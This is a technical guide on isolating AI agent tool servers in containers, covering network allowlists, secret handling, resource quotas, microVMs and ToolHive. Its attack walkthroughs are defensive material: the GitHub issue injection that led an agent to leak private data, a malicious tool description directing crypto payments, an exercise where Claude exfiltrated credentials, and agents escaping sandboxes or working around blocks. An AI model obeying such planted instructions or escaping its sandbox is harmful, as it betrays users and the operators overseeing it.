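# Zero-trust container isolation for AI agent tools: network blocking, secret protection, resource quotas and signed images

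## Agent tools, containers and the zero-trust rule

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model picks an action, a program called a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. Tools can read files, query databases, call web services or run code. A tool server offers one or more tools to an agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP has become the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

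An attacker who takes control of a tool server can reach everything that server can reach. Container isolation limits this access by running each tool server in its own container, a group of processes that the operating system separates from the rest of the machine. The operator gives each container only the network destinations, credentials and computing resources that its tool server needs. These limits follow from the zero-trust rule that no program or request is trusted just because of where it runs, so the operator must explicitly allow each access.

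The running example is a tool server that works with the issues of a single repository on GitHub, where developers host source code. An issue is a discussion thread attached to a repository, and anyone with an account can open one on a public repository. The server has one tool that reads issues and another that posts comments on them. It holds one token, a secret 40-character string that GitHub accepts as proof of identity. It needs to reach only api.github.com on TCP port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The host machine has 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory.

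### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user asks the agent to answer a question posted in issue 17. The user's AI application contains an MCP client, the component that exchanges messages with tool servers. In the exchange described in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The client adds this list to the text that the model reads.

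The model then selects the tool that reads issues and writes out the argument, issue 17. The model only produces text and never opens a connection itself. The client turns that text into a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server checks the arguments, calls GitHub's web API with its token, and returns the text of the issue. The client passes this text to the model, which drafts an answer and selects the comment tool. The second call takes the same route.

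Many deployments put a gateway on this route. A gateway is a trusted program between the agent and the tool servers that starts the servers, passes calls on and enforces rules. Docker's *MCP Gateway*, an open source program from the company that popularised containers, works in this order when a call arrives:

1. It looks up which server handles the requested tool.
2. If that server is not running, it starts the server as a container.
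3. It injects any credentials that the server needs and applies the security restrictions.
4. It forwards the call, waits for the result and returns the result to the AI application.

A tool call does not have to cross a network. In the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* transport (2026), the client starts the server as a child process, writes each message as one line to the server's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output. A gateway can attach to a container's input and output in the same way. An operator can therefore block all of a tool server's network access without stopping it from receiving and answering calls.

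### The same server on a laptop

Many users skip the gateway and paste a command into the settings of a desktop application, which launches the tool server directly on their computer. The server then runs with the user's permissions. The GitHub server needs only one token and one network destination, but it can read every file that the user can read, including private keys, saved browser sessions and the source code of unrelated projects. Unless the application removes them, the server also inherits the application's environment variables, where developers commonly keep passwords and cloud credentials. It can connect to any address on the internet, to other machines on the office network, and to services on the laptop that accept only local connections.

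The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack in which a single startup command launches a package and uploads the user's private SSH key, the file used to log in to other machines, to an outside address. The guide advises client developers to show users the complete command before running it, warn them that the server has the same privileges as the client, and run servers in a sandbox that starts with minimal privileges.

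According to InfoQ's *“A Security Nightmare”: Docker Warns of Risks in MCP Toolchains*, Docker analysed thousands of MCP servers in 2025 and reported that over 43% of the tools had command injection flaws, which let an attacker slip operating system commands into a tool's input. It also reported that a third allowed unrestricted network access. Docker sells a remedy, so the percentages deserve some caution. InfoQ also writes that a flaw in one popular package compromised nearly half a million developer environments, but this figure seems to count downloads as break-ins. The package appears to be mcp-remote, which had over 437,000 downloads according to Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The flaw was still serious, because it let a malicious server run code on the machine of anyone who connected to it.

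### Prompt injection

Better code can fix a command injection flaw, but it does much less against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has placed in material the agent reads. A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably distinguishes the user's instructions from text that the model should treat only as information, such as a sentence in a GitHub issue.

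In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's own tool server. Its report *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who had one public repository and several private ones, and had connected an agent to the whole account. The attacker opened an issue on the public repository with instructions hidden in an ordinary-looking request about the project's author. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

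Every component in this attack worked as its developers intended, and Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch. By default, the application asked for confirmation before each tool call, but the researchers noted that many users allow all calls and stop watching. MCP only recommends that a human be able to refuse calls. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the developer Simon Willison traced the problem to what he calls the lethal trifecta: the agent had access to private data, read text that an attacker could write, and could send information out.

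The case also shows a limit of container isolation. The stolen data left through GitHub, the one destination a GitHub tool must be able to reach, so a network block would not have stopped it. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the theft because the agent could not have read anything private. In its guidance, the NSA also attributes the theft to the user having granted the tools blanket access to act on the whole account. The running example therefore confines its token to one repository. For agents that work across several repositories, Invariant Labs proposed a rule with a similar effect, in which a policy program refuses any call that names a different repository from earlier calls in the same session.

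### What may be hostile

An operator has to consider the tool's code, the data the tool reads and the agent's requests separately, because an attack through one can succeed even when the other two are sound. Errico and colleagues group attackers of MCP deployments in nearly the same way.

Hostile code arrives when someone installs a malicious server, or when a legitimate server becomes malicious in an update. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark silently blind-copied the attackers on every email it sent. Names give users little protection. Slack had no official MCP server when Errico and colleagues wrote, yet a public index of Python packages offered two, named slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2. The MCP registry, a public directory of servers, required publishers to prove only that they owned a GitHub repository or a domain, and did not require a code review or malware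 scan. The NSA also notes that a server approved at installation can often change its capabilities without triggering a new request for consent.

An attacker can supply hostile data without access to the server or the agent. In the running example, they need only a GitHub account and an issue.

An agent's request may be harmful even when there is no attacker. Errico and colleagues describe agents that expose secrets while debugging, use a powerful tool where a weaker one would do, and look for a workaround when an operation is blocked. MCP's error handling makes such retries easy, because clients should pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can adjust its arguments and try again. Suppose the GitHub server rejects a login and the agent, trying to help, posts its configuration in issue 17 and asks for assistance. If the configuration contains the token, the agent has published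 it. No check on the format of the arguments would catch this, because the call contains an issue number and a piece of text, as the schema requires.

Security controls belong in components that neither the tool nor the model can change, such as the operating system, the gateway and the network. Malicious code can skip any check its author was supposed to write, and an injected instruction can override a prompt telling the agent to keep secrets.

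### What a container is made of

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It shares the processor, memory, files and network connections among programs, which request them through system calls. A container is a set of ordinary processes to which the Linux kernel applies two mechanisms.

Namespaces control what the processes can see. The kernel gives the container its own view of the file system, running processes, network interfaces and user accounts. The GitHub server can see the files that came with it but not the user's home directory, unless the operator connects a host folder. The kernel uses control groups, or cgroups, to measure and cap the container's processor time, memory and number of processes.

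An image is the package of files and settings from which a container starts. Developers publish images in a registry, an online service from which other machines download them. An image usually has a readable name and a tag such as "latest", which the publisher can later point at different contents. A digest identifies the exact contents of an image. It is a cryptographic hash of the image's manifest, a file that lists the hash of every part of the image, so changing a single byte anywhere in the image produces a different digest.

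All containers on a host share its kernel. If the kernel has a flaw that a process can trigger through a system call, code in a container may use it to break out and take over the host. For untrusted code, operators can choose a stronger boundary, such as a microVM, which is a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

Docker's default settings hide the host's files and environment variables from a container, but they let it connect to the internet and set no limit on its memory or processor time. The GitHub server in such a container could no longer read the user's private keys, but it could still send its own token anywhere. Red Hat's *MCP security logging and runtime security measures* recommends allowing only the system calls, devices, network access and files that the tool needs. In its example, a tool that resizes images gets one working folder and no network access.

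### Zero trust

The term "zero trust" comes from network security, where John Kindervag coined it at the research firm Forrester. Organisations used to defend the edge of their network and trust whatever was inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move around freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, instead assumes that an attacker is already present. A policy decision point decides whether to grant each request for a resource, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection. Each grant gives only the privileges the task requires and does not extend to other resources. Beyond the enforcement point lies an implicit trust zone, where everything is trusted equally. The publication compares this zone to the boarding area of an airport, where nobody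 checks passengers again after security, and advises making it as small as possible.

A tool server installed on a laptop passes one check, the user's decision to install it, and then has free access to the machine. Running each tool server in its own container shrinks the trusted zone to one program. The gateway serves as an enforcement point for tool calls because every call from the agent passes through it. But an enforcement point can apply rules only to the traffic that reaches it, as Rose and colleagues point out, and the GitHub server's own outbound connections don't pass through the gateway. To control them, the operator needs a second enforcement point at the edge of the container's network. Other questions about zero trust for agents are still unsettled. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) seeks public comment on how zero-trust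 principles should apply to agent authorization and whether permissions can change as an agent's context changes.

### Four harms and their controls

Four kinds of harm recur in these cases, and each has a control that addresses it most directly.

| Harm | In the running example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration: data leaves for someone who should not have it | The server sends issue text or files to an attacker's address | Network blocking, with api.github.com on port 443 as the only exception |
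| Credential leakage: a key or token reaches someone who can misuse it | The 40-character token turns up in a comment, a log or a stolen file | Secret protection, which keeps the token out of the container and masks any copy that appears |
| Denial of service: one program starves the others | A runaway loop takes all 16 cores or fills the 64 GB of memory | Resource quotas on the container |
| Tampered dependencies: someone alters the tool or a component inside it | An update to the image contains malicious code | Signed images, which the gateway or host verifies before starting them |

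Products already bundle several of these controls. Docker's *MCP Toolkit* signs the images in its own catalogue, limits each tool container to 1 processor and 2 GB of memory, gives it no access to host files by default and blocks requests that contain secrets. InfoQ reports that Docker's proposed design also starts each tool without outbound network access.

Quotas, unlike detection, work without anyone having to recognize an attack. The NSA warns that an attacker can exhaust a server with legitimate but overly complex tasks, which defenders struggle to tell apart from a busy day. A memory cap applies in both cases. A signature proves only that the holder of a particular key or identity approved an image with a particular digest, so it exposes tampering after that approval. If the makers of the Postmark server had signed their own image, the signature would have verified, and the copies would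 still have gone to the attackers through the email service that users had installed the tool to reach.

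## Decide what each tool needs and choose its boundary

Before blocking anything, the operator has to find out what the tool needs and write it down in a manifest. The manifest lists the files the tool reads or writes, the hosts it contacts, and the environment variables and secrets it uses. The operator then blocks everything else. The manifest for the GitHub issue server is short.

| Need | What the server gets | Reason |
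|---|---|---|
| Files on the host | None | Issue text and comments travel inside the tool calls |
| Temporary files | One small folder in memory | The server's libraries may need somewhere to write |
| Outgoing connections | api.github.com, TCP port 443 | Both tools call GitHub's web API |
| Incoming connections | None | The gateway uses standard input and output |
| Environment variables | The name of the repository | The server works with only one |
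| Secrets | One token that can read and comment on issues in that repository | GitHub requires a login for every comment |
| Other programs | None | The server never runs a shell command |

The operator can draft a list of permissions from the server's documentation and source code, then run the server with only those permissions and see what fails. Each failure needs a human decision, because either the draft missed something or the server attempted something it has no reason to do. For example, if the issue server tries to contact a usage-statistics service, the operator can leave that host off the list, and both tools will probably keep working.

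### Manifests from source code

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe a system that generates a manifest from a server's source code and then enforces it. To choose which permissions a manifest can include, they took 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature, such as tutoring and fraud detection, and matched each to Android app permissions. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone and added ones for running programs and for accessing environment variables and the clipboard.

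An AgentBound manifest lists only general capabilities. The GitHub server would declare two, `mcp.ac.network.client` for outgoing connections and `mcp.ac.system.env.read` for environment variables. When the server starts, the user narrows each capability to a particular folder, web address or variable, so a developer can ship the same manifest to everyone. If an agent requests a permission that the manifest does not cover, AgentBound stops the launch.

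GPT-5 mini reads the server's code and documentation five times and drafts a manifest each time, with a reason for every capability. GPT-5 then merges the drafts, and ordinary software rejects any capability outside the fixed vocabulary. Bühler and colleagues ran the system on the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000 MCP servers, and could process 296. According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of these servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write files. Blocking network or file access for every server would therefore break most of them, so the operator has to narrow each permission server by server.

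The paper's main accuracy figure, 80.9%, is based on only 21 decisions by developers, 17 of which were acceptances. Bühler and colleagues posted the generated manifests on the GitHub pages of 96 servers and asked the developers to check them. About three quarters never replied, four rejected the manifest, and four were still discussing it and were left out of the figure. One developer objected that the server needed access only to certain environment variables, and another said their server never read local files.

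Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which took about 20 minutes each. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries, or about 96%. This overstates the system's accuracy, because most servers need few of the 17 capabilities and the unneeded ones, such as the camera, are easy to rule out. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched the handwritten ones exactly. In 23 of the 29 entries that differed, the system had left out a capability that the researcher had included. Omissions are the safer mistake because people notice when a missing permission breaks a feature, while an unnecessary permission can stay open for years.

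To enforce a manifest, AgentBound starts the server in a Docker container with no privileges and adds only what the user approved. It mounts the approved folders, sets the approved environment variables and writes firewall rules for the approved hosts. The server's code needs no changes. But AgentBound installs the server's package inside the container before it closes the network, and packages from the JavaScript and Python registries can run code during installation. A malicious package could then send out any token already in the container. An operator can avoid this by building the image in advance, so the container installs nothing at startup.

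Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound's enforcement with a server they wrote to steal a private SSH key. Without AgentBound, the server stole the key. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it, and with file system access blocked as well, it could not read the key. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight and some of those in a ninth. In one case, a Google Maps server switched from Google's address to the attacker's while it was running, and the firewall refused the connection.

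Five attacks succeeded because they stayed within the permissions in the manifest. In one, the description of a server that tells the time contained instructions for the model to send cryptocurrency payments through the attacker's address, and a legitimate payment server would have carried out the transfer. Another exploited a flaw that let attackers insert commands into database queries, and the manifest could not block database access because the server needed it to work. The GitHub server has the same weakness, because a comment containing private text would also go through its approved host.

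The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to the start-up time of five servers, not counting downloads. After start-up, each operation took 0.6 milliseconds longer on a MacBook Pro and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Debian Linux machine. A tool server usually starts once per session, and a single reply from a language model takes far longer than either delay.

### Three boundaries

AgentBound depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, so a flaw in either could let a server exceed the permissions in its manifest. Operators can reduce this dependence by choosing a different isolation boundary.

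In an ordinary container, the tool's system calls go straight to the shared host kernel, so an attacker needs only one serious flaw in the kernel code the tool can reach.

gVisor, an open source project from Google, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, called a user-space kernel. It intercepts the tool's system calls and handles most of them without involving the host's kernel. An attacker would first have to break gVisor and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. On a machine with Docker, an operator can install gVisor and switch a container to it with one option, `--runtime=runsc`.

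A microVM uses the processor's virtualisation features to run a complete Linux kernel for one workload. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of only the virtual machine. To reach the host, they would have to break the program that runs the virtual machine or the devices it imitates, such as a disk or network card. Firecracker, which Amazon built for short-lived cloud programs, keeps these devices to a minimum. Kata Containers runs each container in a small virtual machine while letting operators keep their usual container software.

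Published start-up times vary widely. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about the competing system Edera, measured 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata Containers and 2.4 for Firecracker. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives less than 125 milliseconds for Firecracker, and *Tracekit Box* (2026), whose system starts a new Firecracker machine for every agent job, gives the low hundreds of milliseconds. The 2.4-second figure probably includes more start-up work, because that test started Firecracker through container management software, while the faster figures describe the boot of a minimal machine.

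| Boundary | Kernel that handles the tool's system calls | Start-up in *Goldilocks Isolation* | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | 0.57 s | Low |
| gVisor | A user-space kernel, which handles most calls itself | 0.68 s | Almost none for pure computation, about 2 times slower for simple system calls, 10 to 200 times slower for programs that constantly open and close files |
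| MicroVM | Its own Linux kernel | 1.9 s (Kata Containers), 2.4 s (Firecracker) | High in Anthropic's rating, although Firecracker adds less than 5 MiB of memory per machine |

Downloading a container image often takes longer than setting up the isolation boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started an ordinary container from an image that included three Python libraries and was not yet on the host. The code was ready to run after 17.4 seconds, of which downloading and unpacking the libraries took 15.0 seconds and starting the container and loading them took 2.1 seconds. When the researchers instead restored a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with one library already loaded, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. An operator who wants faster starts should therefore keep images on the host before considering a weaker boundary. They can also start microVMs in advance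 and leave them idle until an agent needs them.

Start-up time matters more for agents that run many tiny scripts. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can add too much overhead to a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. It proposes restricting the process directly with Linux features that need no administrator rights, and aims for a start-up time below 10 milliseconds. But the script would still share the host's kernel. The GitHub server wouldn't benefit from faster start-up because it stays open for a whole session.

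MicroVMs can also interfere with normal work. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS in 23 tests of everyday capabilities. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own system, each passed 19 tests, and the other three each passed 12.

### Kernel flaws and configuration mistakes

The reason to use a microVM is that containers share the host's kernel, which can have security flaws. On April 29, 2026, researchers disclosed one called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which lets an ordinary program gain administrator privileges. It affected Linux kernels going back to about 2017, and an attacker could use it from a container with Docker's default settings. Docker (2026) warned that the effects could spread to the host and to other containers. A kernel update fixes the flaw, but many Linux distributions had none ready when the exploit became public. Docker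 Engine 29.4.3 blocks the vulnerable feature on machines that enforce its new AppArmor or SELinux rules.

Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the security company Depthfirst, which counted 5,976 Linux kernel flaws published since the start of 2026 and concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary. The total exaggerates the danger to a well-configured container, which cannot reach much of the vulnerable code. The article's main example is a flaw that an attacker can use only with permission to administer the network, which an operator can easily remove from a tool. The Copy Fail flaw needed no such permission, though, so careful settings would not have been enough to protect an unpatched machine.

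MicroVM software has flaws too, often in the parts that connect the virtual machine to the host. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Уязвимость в Kata Containers, позволяющая обойти изоляцию контейнера*, a flaw in Kata Containers' file sharing (CVE-2026-47243), fixed in version 3.31.0, let an attacker with root access in the container create files on the host and run code there. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than alternatives such as gVisor, because their security depends on the software that runs them and emulates their devices.

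Configuration mistakes may matter more than the type of boundary. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces SandboxEscapeBench (2026), a test in which advanced models reliably broke out of containers with common configuration mistakes. A stronger boundary doesn't correct such mistakes. If an operator shares their home directory with a microVM, a hostile tool inside it can read their private keys without attacking either kernel. Operators should therefore get the settings right first. The type of boundary still matters, though, because even a correctly configured container depends on the host's kernel.

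The choice depends mainly on whose code runs inside the boundary. The GitHub server runs a fixed program and never starts another one. If the operator trusts its publisher and keeps the host's kernel up to date, an ordinary container with strict settings is reasonable. If the operator knows little about the publisher, gVisor is a precaution that adds little overhead, since the server spends most of its time waiting for GitHub and makes few system calls. A tool that runs code written by the model, or installs packages on request, should have a microVM, because anyone who can influence the model can choose the code it runs, and in an ordinary container that code would share the host's kernel.

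### Container settings, one by one

The following command starts the GitHub server with the settings this choice requires. It leaves the network open and does not limit memory or processor time.

```bash
docker run -i --rm \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=16m \
  github-issues
```

The `-i` option keeps the server's standard input open so the gateway can send messages, and `--rm` deletes the container when the server stops.

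Many images run as root, the administrator account, unless the operator chooses another user. By default, root inside a Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host, so an attacker who breaks out may have full control of the host. Docker's `--user 1000:1000` option runs the server as an ordinary user. If an image needs root, the operator can set Docker's `--userns-remap` option, which maps the container's root account to an unprivileged account on the host.

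**Dropped capabilities.** Linux divides the powers of root into capabilities. One lets a program change network settings, and another covers a wide range of system administration. Docker gives each container a limited set by default, and `--cap-drop ALL` removes them all. The GitHub server needs none, because a program can open outgoing connections without them.

Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. The `no-new-privileges` option prevents the server from gaining rights by starting one of these programs.

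**System-call filter.** Linux's seccomp feature blocks chosen system calls before the kernel runs them. By default, Docker applies a filter that blocks about 44 calls, so the command needs no extra option. A stricter filter can block more, but the operator must retest the tool after each update in case it needs a new call.

Copy Fail showed the limits of such a filter. Docker changed its default filter to block the vulnerable kernel feature, but the filter could not inspect the details of an older system call that reached the same feature. Docker then blocked the older call entirely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Docker Engine 29.4.3 restored the call and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems that check the operation whichever call the program uses. On a machine that uses neither system, only a kernel update fully protects against Copy Fail.

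The `--read-only` option makes the container's root filesystem read-only, so the server cannot change any file that came with its image. An attacker who takes over the server cannot replace its code or leave behind a program for the next call. The `--tmpfs` option adds the temporary folder from the manifest. This folder exists only in memory, holds up to 16 MB and disappears when the container stops. Programs cannot run directly from it.

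A mount makes a host folder available inside the container. The GitHub server needs no host files, so the command contains no mount. When a tool does need a folder, the operator should share the smallest one that works and make it read-only if possible. Even read-only access can expose secrets. Anthropic lists files that operators should exclude or clean before sharing a folder, including `.env` files, cloud login files, package registry settings and private keys.

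Operators should never mount the Docker socket into a tool's container. Programs use this socket file to send commands to Docker Engine, the background program that manages containers and normally runs as root. A tool that can use the socket can start another container with access to the whole host, so the tool's other restrictions no longer protect it. Mounting the socket read-only does not help, because programs can still send commands through it. A gateway that starts containers may need its own access to the socket.

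Removing the socket does not protect against every flaw in Docker itself, so operators have to update Docker as well as the kernel. In August 2025, Docker Desktop 4.44.3 fixed a flaw that let a malicious container control Docker Engine with no socket mounted (CVE-2025-9074). In 2024, version 1.1.12 of runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, fixed a file-handling flaw that gave attackers access to the host's files (CVE-2024-21626). Debian's *CVE-2026-42306* describes a timing flaw in Docker's file-copy command that could let a malicious container overwrite files on the host. Docker Engine 29.5.1 fixes it.

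### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's microVM product for coding agents, puts the boundary around the agent rather than around each tool. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each agent runs in its own microVM and can act as administrator inside it. Docker relies on the virtual machine itself, not on restrictions inside it, to protect the host. Programs on the host control the agent's network access and add credentials to its requests.

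Each microVM also contains its own Docker Engine. Coding agents often build images and start containers, and giving them the host's Docker socket would give them control of the host. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* calls this private engine the key difference for coding agents.

A DevOps group at the University of Cambridge is trying Docker Sandboxes because its members' computers hold cloud credentials and keys to production systems. The university's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes the microVM as a materially stronger boundary than a container. The group calls its approach provisional and warns that isolation does not show whether the agent's code is correct or safe to use.

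The user chooses how the agent gets its project files, and Docker offers three modes:

- In a mountless sandbox, the agent sees no project folder from the host and works only with files inside the virtual machine.
- With a direct mount, the agent edits the user's own project folder, and every change appears on the host at once. The `sbx run` command uses this mode by default.
- In clone mode, the agent can read the user's repository but works on a private copy. Its changes reach the host only when the user fetches them.

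Docker's documentation acknowledges that, in direct mode, the agent can change files that the user's computer later runs outside the sandbox. These include Git hooks (scripts that run when a developer saves or uploads changes), project settings that can make a code editor run tasks when the developer opens the project, build files, and the settings of other AI tools. Git hooks are easy to miss because they do not appear in Git's normal list of changes. Docker advises users to treat the modified files like a stranger's contribution and review them before doing anything that might run them.

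Clone mode prevents the agent from planting such files directly in the user's repository, but the agent can still read the repository's contents, including passwords in an `.env` file that Git ignores. Users therefore have to keep secrets outside the project folder in this mode too.

Shared folders have also been a source of flaws in Docker Sandboxes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let sandboxed code write to a folder the user had shared as read-only. According to Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, Docker fixed two more flaws on September 7, 2026, in version 0.42.0. Both involved links that led out of the shared workspace, and one let a malicious sandbox reach other files on a Mac. Docker told users who could not update to use clone mode and not to add writable host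 folders.

The documentation also describes a gap that affects the GitHub server. Local MCP servers that communicate through standard input and output run on the host, outside the microVM, and the agent reaches them through a gateway. Docker tells users to treat these servers as trusted parts of the host. If a user sandboxes the agent but registers the GitHub server as a local command, the server keeps the user's normal permissions and can read the private keys that the agent cannot. If the local command starts a container, that container runs on the host's Docker Engine with whatever settings the command contains. The GitHub server therefore needs its manifest and its strict container settings even when the agent runs in a microVM.

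## Block the network and open only the needed destinations

The command that starts the GitHub server still leaves the network open, because Docker containers can reach all IP addresses by default, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Docker network hardening*. A hostile tool can send out whatever it has read, and an attacker can use an outgoing connection to control the container remotely. NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers it mandatory to block AI agents' network traffic to all but known-good destinations.

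A network block still works when the model's judgment fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, its coding agent, with a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic's classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence was to block the outgoing request and keep the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

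### Tools that need no network

Docker's `--network none` option leaves a container with only a loopback interface, which carries traffic between programs inside the container. Tool calls still arrive through standard input and output, so a tool that resizes images or tells the time still works. So does aws-diagram, a server that draws diagrams and saves them in a folder. Stacklok's *Network isolation* uses it as the example of a server with an empty allowlist. OpenClaw, an open source AI agent, runs its sandboxed tools without a network by default, according to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*.

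Running a new server without a network is also an easy way to test whether it needs one. The GitHub server would start and list its two tools, because their descriptions are part of its code, but it would fail when the agent asked for issue 17. If a server that should work only on local files fails in the same way, it is trying to connect to a destination that its manifest does not list.

According to the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated for 296 popular MCP servers, 83.1% need the network and 74.1% read files. At least 57.2% must therefore do both, which is about three quarters of the servers that read files. This suggests that Docker's *Securing MCP Servers* is too hopeful in estimating that servers with access to files should need no network 99% of the time. Some of the servers may read only their own settings, but an operator should still expect many tools to ask for both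 permissions.

An operator can sometimes split such a tool into two servers, one with only file access and one with only network access. But the agent reads the output of both, so a prompt injection can still get it to pass text from one to the other.

### A private network with one way out

The GitHub server needs to reach only one destination. Its container usually sits on a private network with no route to the internet, and an egress proxy holds the allowlist and makes outgoing connections on the server's behalf. This setup also needs a controlled resolver for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as api.github.com into IP addresses.

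These commands build the two networks and place the proxy between them:

```bash
docker network create --internal issues-internal
docker network create issues-external
docker run -d --name issues-egress --network issues-external egress-proxy
docker network connect issues-internal issues-egress
```

The `--internal` option creates the network without a route out. The name `egress-proxy` stands for an image that contains proxy software, such as the open source program Squid, and an allowlist with one entry. The proxy joins both networks, while the GitHub server joins only the internal one. The operator adds two options to the command that starts the server:

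```bash
  --network issues-internal \
  -e HTTPS_PROXY=http://issues-egress:3128 \
```

A request to GitHub then takes this route:

1. The server's web library finds the proxy's address in the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable and connects to it.
2. It sends a short unencrypted request, `CONNECT api.github.com:443`.
3. The proxy compares the host and port with its allowlist. If they match, it looks up GitHub's address and opens the connection. Otherwise it returns error 403.
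4. The server sets up encryption with GitHub through this connection. The proxy passes the encrypted data in both directions and cannot read it.

Malicious code can ignore the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable and try to connect directly, but the attempt fails because the internal network has no route out. On an ordinary Docker network, the proxy logs traffic only from programs that respect the variable, and nothing stops a hostile tool from bypassing it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the head of the software company Coder, describes the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which rates the strength of a sandbox's controls from 0 to 4. Proxy variables get a 1 because programs can ignore them. Leaving a resource, such as a network device, out of the sandbox entirely gets a 4.

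The proxy looks up GitHub's IP address, so the server's own resolver only has to answer lookups for the proxy's name and can refuse all others.

### ToolHive

ToolHive, a program from Stacklok that runs MCP servers in containers, builds this arrangement automatically. Since version 0.30.1, it has done so by default for every server that a user starts with `thv run`. Each server gets its own internal network, an egress proxy and a DNS container. ToolHive adds a second proxy for incoming requests if the server uses HTTP instead of standard input and output. The egress proxy is Squid unless the operator chooses Envoy, which ToolHive has supported since version 0.41.0.

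The operator writes the allowlist in a file called a permission profile. This one fits the running example:

```json
{
  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "insecure_allow_all": false,
      "allow_host": ["api.github.com"],
      "allow_port": [443]
    }
  }
}
```

ToolHive's registry supplies a broader profile for GitHub's official server, which allows `.github.com` and `.githubusercontent.com` on port 443. The leading dot admits every subdomain, including gist.github.com, where anyone with an account can publish text. The issue server needs none of these extra hosts, so the operator should replace the default profile.

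Two of ToolHive's defaults can mislead an operator. If the user passes no profile and the server does not come from the registry, ToolHive applies a built-in profile that permits all outgoing HTTP and HTTPS traffic. Network isolation is then on, but the server can still send data to any website. The other trap is Docker's `--network host` option, which connects the container directly to the host's network. ToolHive drops its isolation in that case and only writes a warning to the log. If the command also contains `--isolate-network`, ToolHive refuses to start the server. The option is redundant in normal use, but it is worth including for this reason:

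```bash
thv run --isolate-network --permission-profile ./github-issues.json github-issues
```

Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?* demonstrates the filter with a server that fetches web pages. The profile allowed only stacklok.com, and the author asked the AI assistant GitHub Copilot to fetch pages from stacklok.com and anthropic.com. The proxy logged a successful connection to the first and `TCP_DENIED/403` for the second. Each log entry contained the host and port but no page address, because the proxy could read only the `CONNECT` request.

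The log also helps explain failures. If the GitHub server is not working, the operator can run `docker logs github-issues-egress` and look for the host the server tried to reach. A denied entry means the profile does not allow that host. If the host does not appear, the server never used the proxy, perhaps because its web library ignores the proxy variables.

Stacklok suggests starting an unfamiliar server with no permissions and reading the denied requests to find out what it needs. A malicious server's log would also contain the attacker's address, so the operator has to check each entry against the tool's purpose before allowing it. When Stacklok's article appeared in June 2025, the log existed only inside the proxy's container, so operators had to copy it elsewhere to keep it.

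ToolHive's proxy handles only HTTP and HTTPS, so Stacklok tells users whose server needs a direct database connection to turn isolation off with `--isolate-network=false`. The server can then connect anywhere, which is far more access than it needs to reach one database. A firewall rule for the database's address and port would be much narrower.

### The default in Docker's gateway

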